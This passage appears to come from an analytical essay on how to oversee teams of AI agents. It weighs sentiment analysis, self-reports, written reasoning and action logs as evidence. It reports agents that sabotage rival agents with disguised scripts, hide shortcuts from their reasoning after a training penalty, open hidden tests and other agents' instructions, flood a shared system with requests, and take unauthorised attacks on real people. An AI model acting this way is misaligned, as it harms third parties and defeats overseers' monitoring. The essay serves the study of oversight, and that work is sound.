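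One comment described a memory leak, confirmed that the latest code had fixed it and ended with "Thanks!" All four human readers labelled it "love", but one tool classified it as neutral and the other three as negative. Another comment reported that somebody had committed a patch. "Commit" and "patch" are technical terms here, but a dictionary of emotional words lists some positive meanings for "commit" and some negative ones for "patch".

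These errors can change a study's conclusions. When Jongeling and colleagues repeated two published studies with a different tool, they could not confirm the original results. Agreement with the human readers rose to 0.72 on the comments that all four tools labeled the same way, but there were only 53 of these. LIWC was not tested, but it counts single words, so it can make the same kind of mistake.

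Tools built for software text do better. *A Benchmark Study on Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering Research* (2018) found substantial to perfect agreement between these tools, which almost never confused positive with negative. But *Assessment of Off-the-Shelf SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools* (2020) found that different tools could still give contradictory results in fine-grained analyses. *Looks Good To Me*, which tested tools on pull-request discussions, found them weakest on the negative messages that a worried manager would most want to find.

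A current language model would probably understand the thank-you message. But even a perfect reading of tone helps an overseer only if the wording is the writer's own, not a style someone else imposed. Each writer's wording also has to be stable enough for earlier messages to be a guide to later ones, and it has to correlate with what the writer does.

People meet these conditions only in part. Employees choose their own words, though they may do so carefully when a manager can read them. Their style also seems fairly stable. Licorish and MacDonell found that each of the five core members who worked in more than one Jazz project used similar proportions of first-person, social and "should"-type words across projects, though a test this small could easily miss a difference. The connection with conduct has the least support, since none of the attitude scores reliably followed the amount of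 work people did.

### Training and prompts set an agent's tone

An agent's style is much less its own than a person's is, because companies train language models to be helpful and pleasant, and whoever sets up an agent can change its tone with a line in the prompt. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave personality questionnaires to six models before and after this kind of training. The trained versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their answers varied about 40% less. An overseer should therefore expect a calm, cooperative tone from almost any agent, including one that is doing badly.

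Changing a model's tone also doesn't necessarily change its behavior. Han and colleagues expected an agreeable person to give in when someone disagreed with their answer to a moral dilemma. When they told models to be agreeable, the models rated themselves as much more agreeable but were no more likely to give in to a user who disagreed. The models in this study are now old, and most were small.

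*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between style and substance in newer models doing everyday tasks. The researchers told two Gemma 4 models to adopt behaviours that the models rarely showed. In the larger model, heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% of runs to 98.4%, while citing sources throughout an answer rose only from 4.1% to 6.6%. Use of the requested way of handling missing information rose from 1.6% to 11.6% in the larger model and did not increase in the smaller one.

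An agent's LIWC score could thus depend mostly on its instructions. If a prompt tells an orchestrator to write as part of a team, the orchestrator will probably use "we" words more often, whether or not it passes on what its workers need to know.

### Copies of one model share a character

Agents have stable habits. Song and colleagues observed 18 models on 86 tasks and recorded 23 aspects of their work, such as when they asked the user questions and whether they checked their results. They built one profile of each model from half of the tasks and another from the other half. Matching the two sets of profiles identified the right model about 90% of the time.

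But these habits belong to the model, so every copy of it in a team has them. Anthropic points out that agents differ only in their context, model and scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools and instructions). When these are the same, agents make very similar choices even when they have many options. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, all the agents came online at the same time, and 18 of 30 named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop".

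Agents can also make the same choice in more serious decisions. In another experiment, agents had to share a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with programs that asked for a turn 30 times per second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. An overseer would not have found a single agent responsible, because they had all made the same bad decision.

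This makes a core member less distinctive than in a human team, where a person may reach the core through unusual experience, skill or energy. In a team of copies, any agent given the central position would probably have acted in much the same way. If an orchestrator writes a poor plan, a new copy with the same instructions may write a similar one. Changing the orchestrator's model or the information it receives is more likely to help.

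Context can still make copies behave differently. Twelve of the 30 agents chose other branch names, and the copies that searched for security flaws came to specialise in different kinds. Anthropic expects agents outside its experiments to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and many will run other companies' models. To learn how two copies differ, an overseer should compare what they have read.

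In teams that mix models, character is again useful for deciding where to place oversight. Song and colleagues found that most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions when information was missing, while Qwen and Google's models often filled the gap without mentioning it. Unstated assumptions cause interface faults, so an overseer might first test the handovers from models with that habit. Each model would need to be checked for the habit only once, because the result applies to all its copies. The maker's name is a less reliable guide, since the Claude models in the study differed considerably from one another.

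### What agents say about themselves and what they do

An overseer could also ask an agent how it would behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well such answers predict behavior. The study measured how often 12 models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, cheating on a task or breaking a policy, and how these rates varied with the situation. Each model also predicted its own rates, and the study compared these with predictions that did not depend on self-knowledge.

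| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same question about AI agents in general, after seeing them | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing them | 0.35 |
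| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models knew something about how AI agents behave but little about themselves. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviour, the models put their own rate 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. An overseer who asks should therefore ask about agents in general, though measuring behaviour is better. On one test of whether agents follow policies, other models' behaviour did not predict a given model's behaviour (−0.09), so the overseer would have to measure the model in question.

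Questionnaires have similar problems. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits that language models have, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers. The models' answers were very consistent, but their average correlation with people's ratings of samples of the models' behaviour was only 0.09. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40.

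Using another model as the judge can hide this gap. For responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by AI judges but only 0.18 with ratings by people. An automated checker could therefore seem to confirm an agent's favorable self-description when a person would disagree. This difference was found for a single trait across 25 models, so the result needs replicating.

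Some results are better. When Song and colleagues asked models to pick their typical behaviour from a list, the answer matched their most frequent behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random choice. Blandfort and Pawar also cite work in which stated preferences predicted behaviour in particular settings.

Sometimes a statement is useless because every agent makes it. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), an AI judge rated how firmly agents committed, before a test, to following the rules. Every run of every model scored at least 4 out of 5. Under pressure, agents then broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. The promises therefore could not help anyone pick out the runs in which an agent would break the rules.

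These studies asked agents about themselves, whereas Licorish and MacDonell inferred attitudes from messages that people wrote for other reasons. An agent's ordinary messages might be more informative than its answers to a questionnaire. But the main reason for assuming so was that a model that describes itself as cautious would act cautiously, and given these results, we can no longer expect that.

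A security incident shows how much agents' actions can differ from their stated judgement. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on a hacking exercise it had run 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented people to try to persuade an open-source project to accept malicious code.

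The institute replayed this scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. But when researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, so an interview before the exercise could have given false reassurance. The result also suggests that a second copy, which sees only the proposed action and isn't trying to win the exercise, might object to an attack that the working agent would carry out.

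### Reasoning that agents write as they work

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text may be more informative than an interview because the model produces it while deciding what to do, but training can easily make it less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, an apparent improvement, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

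The penalty had taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. An overseer who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have overestimated the progress. For this reason, Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A company that buys a model usually cannot check how its maker trained it, so it cannot know how far to trust reasoning that mentions no shortcuts.

The same figures support the reply that written reasoning is still worth reading. Before the penalty took effect, nearly nine in ten of the model's shortcuts appeared in its written reasoning, and almost two thirds still did afterwards. Finding a shortcut there is strong evidence that the model took or considered one, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it did not.

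In a set of experiments, Anthropic told three copies of a model to move the same program to a new programming language, but assigned each copy a different one. The agents were at first unaware of each other, but soon began to sabotage one another. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's version and labelled this step "camouflage". An Opus 4.8 agent noted that a script for killing competing programs should "pretend to be a system health monitor". Someone who saw only the script's name might have left it alone, but the agent's notes revealed the disguise.

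These passages show that searching the text for plans can work where judging its tone would not. Both notes are matter-of-fact, so a count of negative words would probably have missed them. Anthropic chose the passages because they are revealing, so they do not show how often an agent writes down a plan to deceive.

### The decoy test file

An overseer with a log of actions can see what an agent did even if the agent doesn't mention it, as Destefanis and Aste discovered after their main experiment. They had placed the hidden tests outside each agent's working folder but had not blocked access to them. Agents had opened the tests in 234 runs and the reference solution in 77. In 129 runs, an agent had also read another agent's private instructions. Nothing in the prompts told the agents to look for these files or forbade it.

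The researchers then ran 244 more teams of eight agents in a sealed version of the experiment. They replaced the real files with decoys that had the same names but contained only a placeholder. In 80% of the runs, at least one agent opened the decoy for the hidden tests. In 66%, at least one opened the decoy for another agent's instructions.

These percentages count runs, so they could make the behaviour look more common among agents than it was. If each of the eight agents had the same probability *p* of opening the decoy, independently of the others, then

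1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.8,

which gives a *p* of about 0.18. Fewer than one agent in five would be enough to produce the result. The real share may differ, since copies of one model tend to do the same thing and agents may have told one another about the file. The published figures also do not show whether the busiest agents opened it more often than the others.

Destefanis and Aste describe the behaviour as an unprompted tendency to seek out grading material. The agent may also have just been exploring the project, as programmers often do when they start work in an unfamiliar one, looking around and reading the tests. The log records that an agent opened the file but not why.

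According to Destefanis and Aste, agents in the main runs openly reported what they had found, which counts against the idea that they were trying to deceive anyone. A careful reader of their messages could also have discovered the problem, but the log would have recorded the same action even if an agent had kept quiet about it.

Action logs are also incomplete. The researchers recorded what agents did with the standard file tools but missed files that agents read by typing a command, so the true figures may be higher. A decoy file is still one of the easiest checks to run, since no legitimate task requires opening it, and an alert on that one file covers every agent in the team, core or peripheral.

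### Which findings depend on attitudes

Most of what the human studies offer an overseer does not depend on attitudes. The table separates the questions an overseer can answer with counts and logs from those that require reading the messages or inferring a state of mind.

| Question | Evidence in human teams | Best evidence in agent teams |
|---|---|---|
| Who does most of the work? | Counts of messages and task changes | The same counts, with file edits included |
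| Which tasks does only one member know about? | Lists of who posted on each task | Logs of what each agent has read and written |
| Which interfaces lack coordination? | Dependencies compared with messages | The same comparison, plus tests of the interface |
| Who supplies information, and who asks for it? | Reading and classifying messages | The same, since a question is a question whoever writes it |
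| Who is confident, negative or team-minded? | Word counts, with weak results | Tests of the model's behaviour |
| Who is overloaded or losing interest? | Wording and interviews | Changes in what the agent does |

The first four questions apply to agents almost unchanged. Classifying messages takes more effort than counting them, but it does not require a theory of the writer's character.

The Jazz studies never established that word counts reveal confidence or team spirit in people, so being unable to use them this way with agents is a smaller loss than it may seem. The bigger loss is that a manager who knows a colleague well can notice when a message sounds unlike them and ask what is wrong. With an agent, an unusual tone may mean only that somebody edited its prompt, and its answer to the question would be poor evidence.

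Signs of overload, at least, can appear in an agent's actions. Cursor's overloaded executor, for instance, began doing its workers' tasks itself. Software can check logs for this by flagging an orchestrator that starts editing files it had assigned to a worker.
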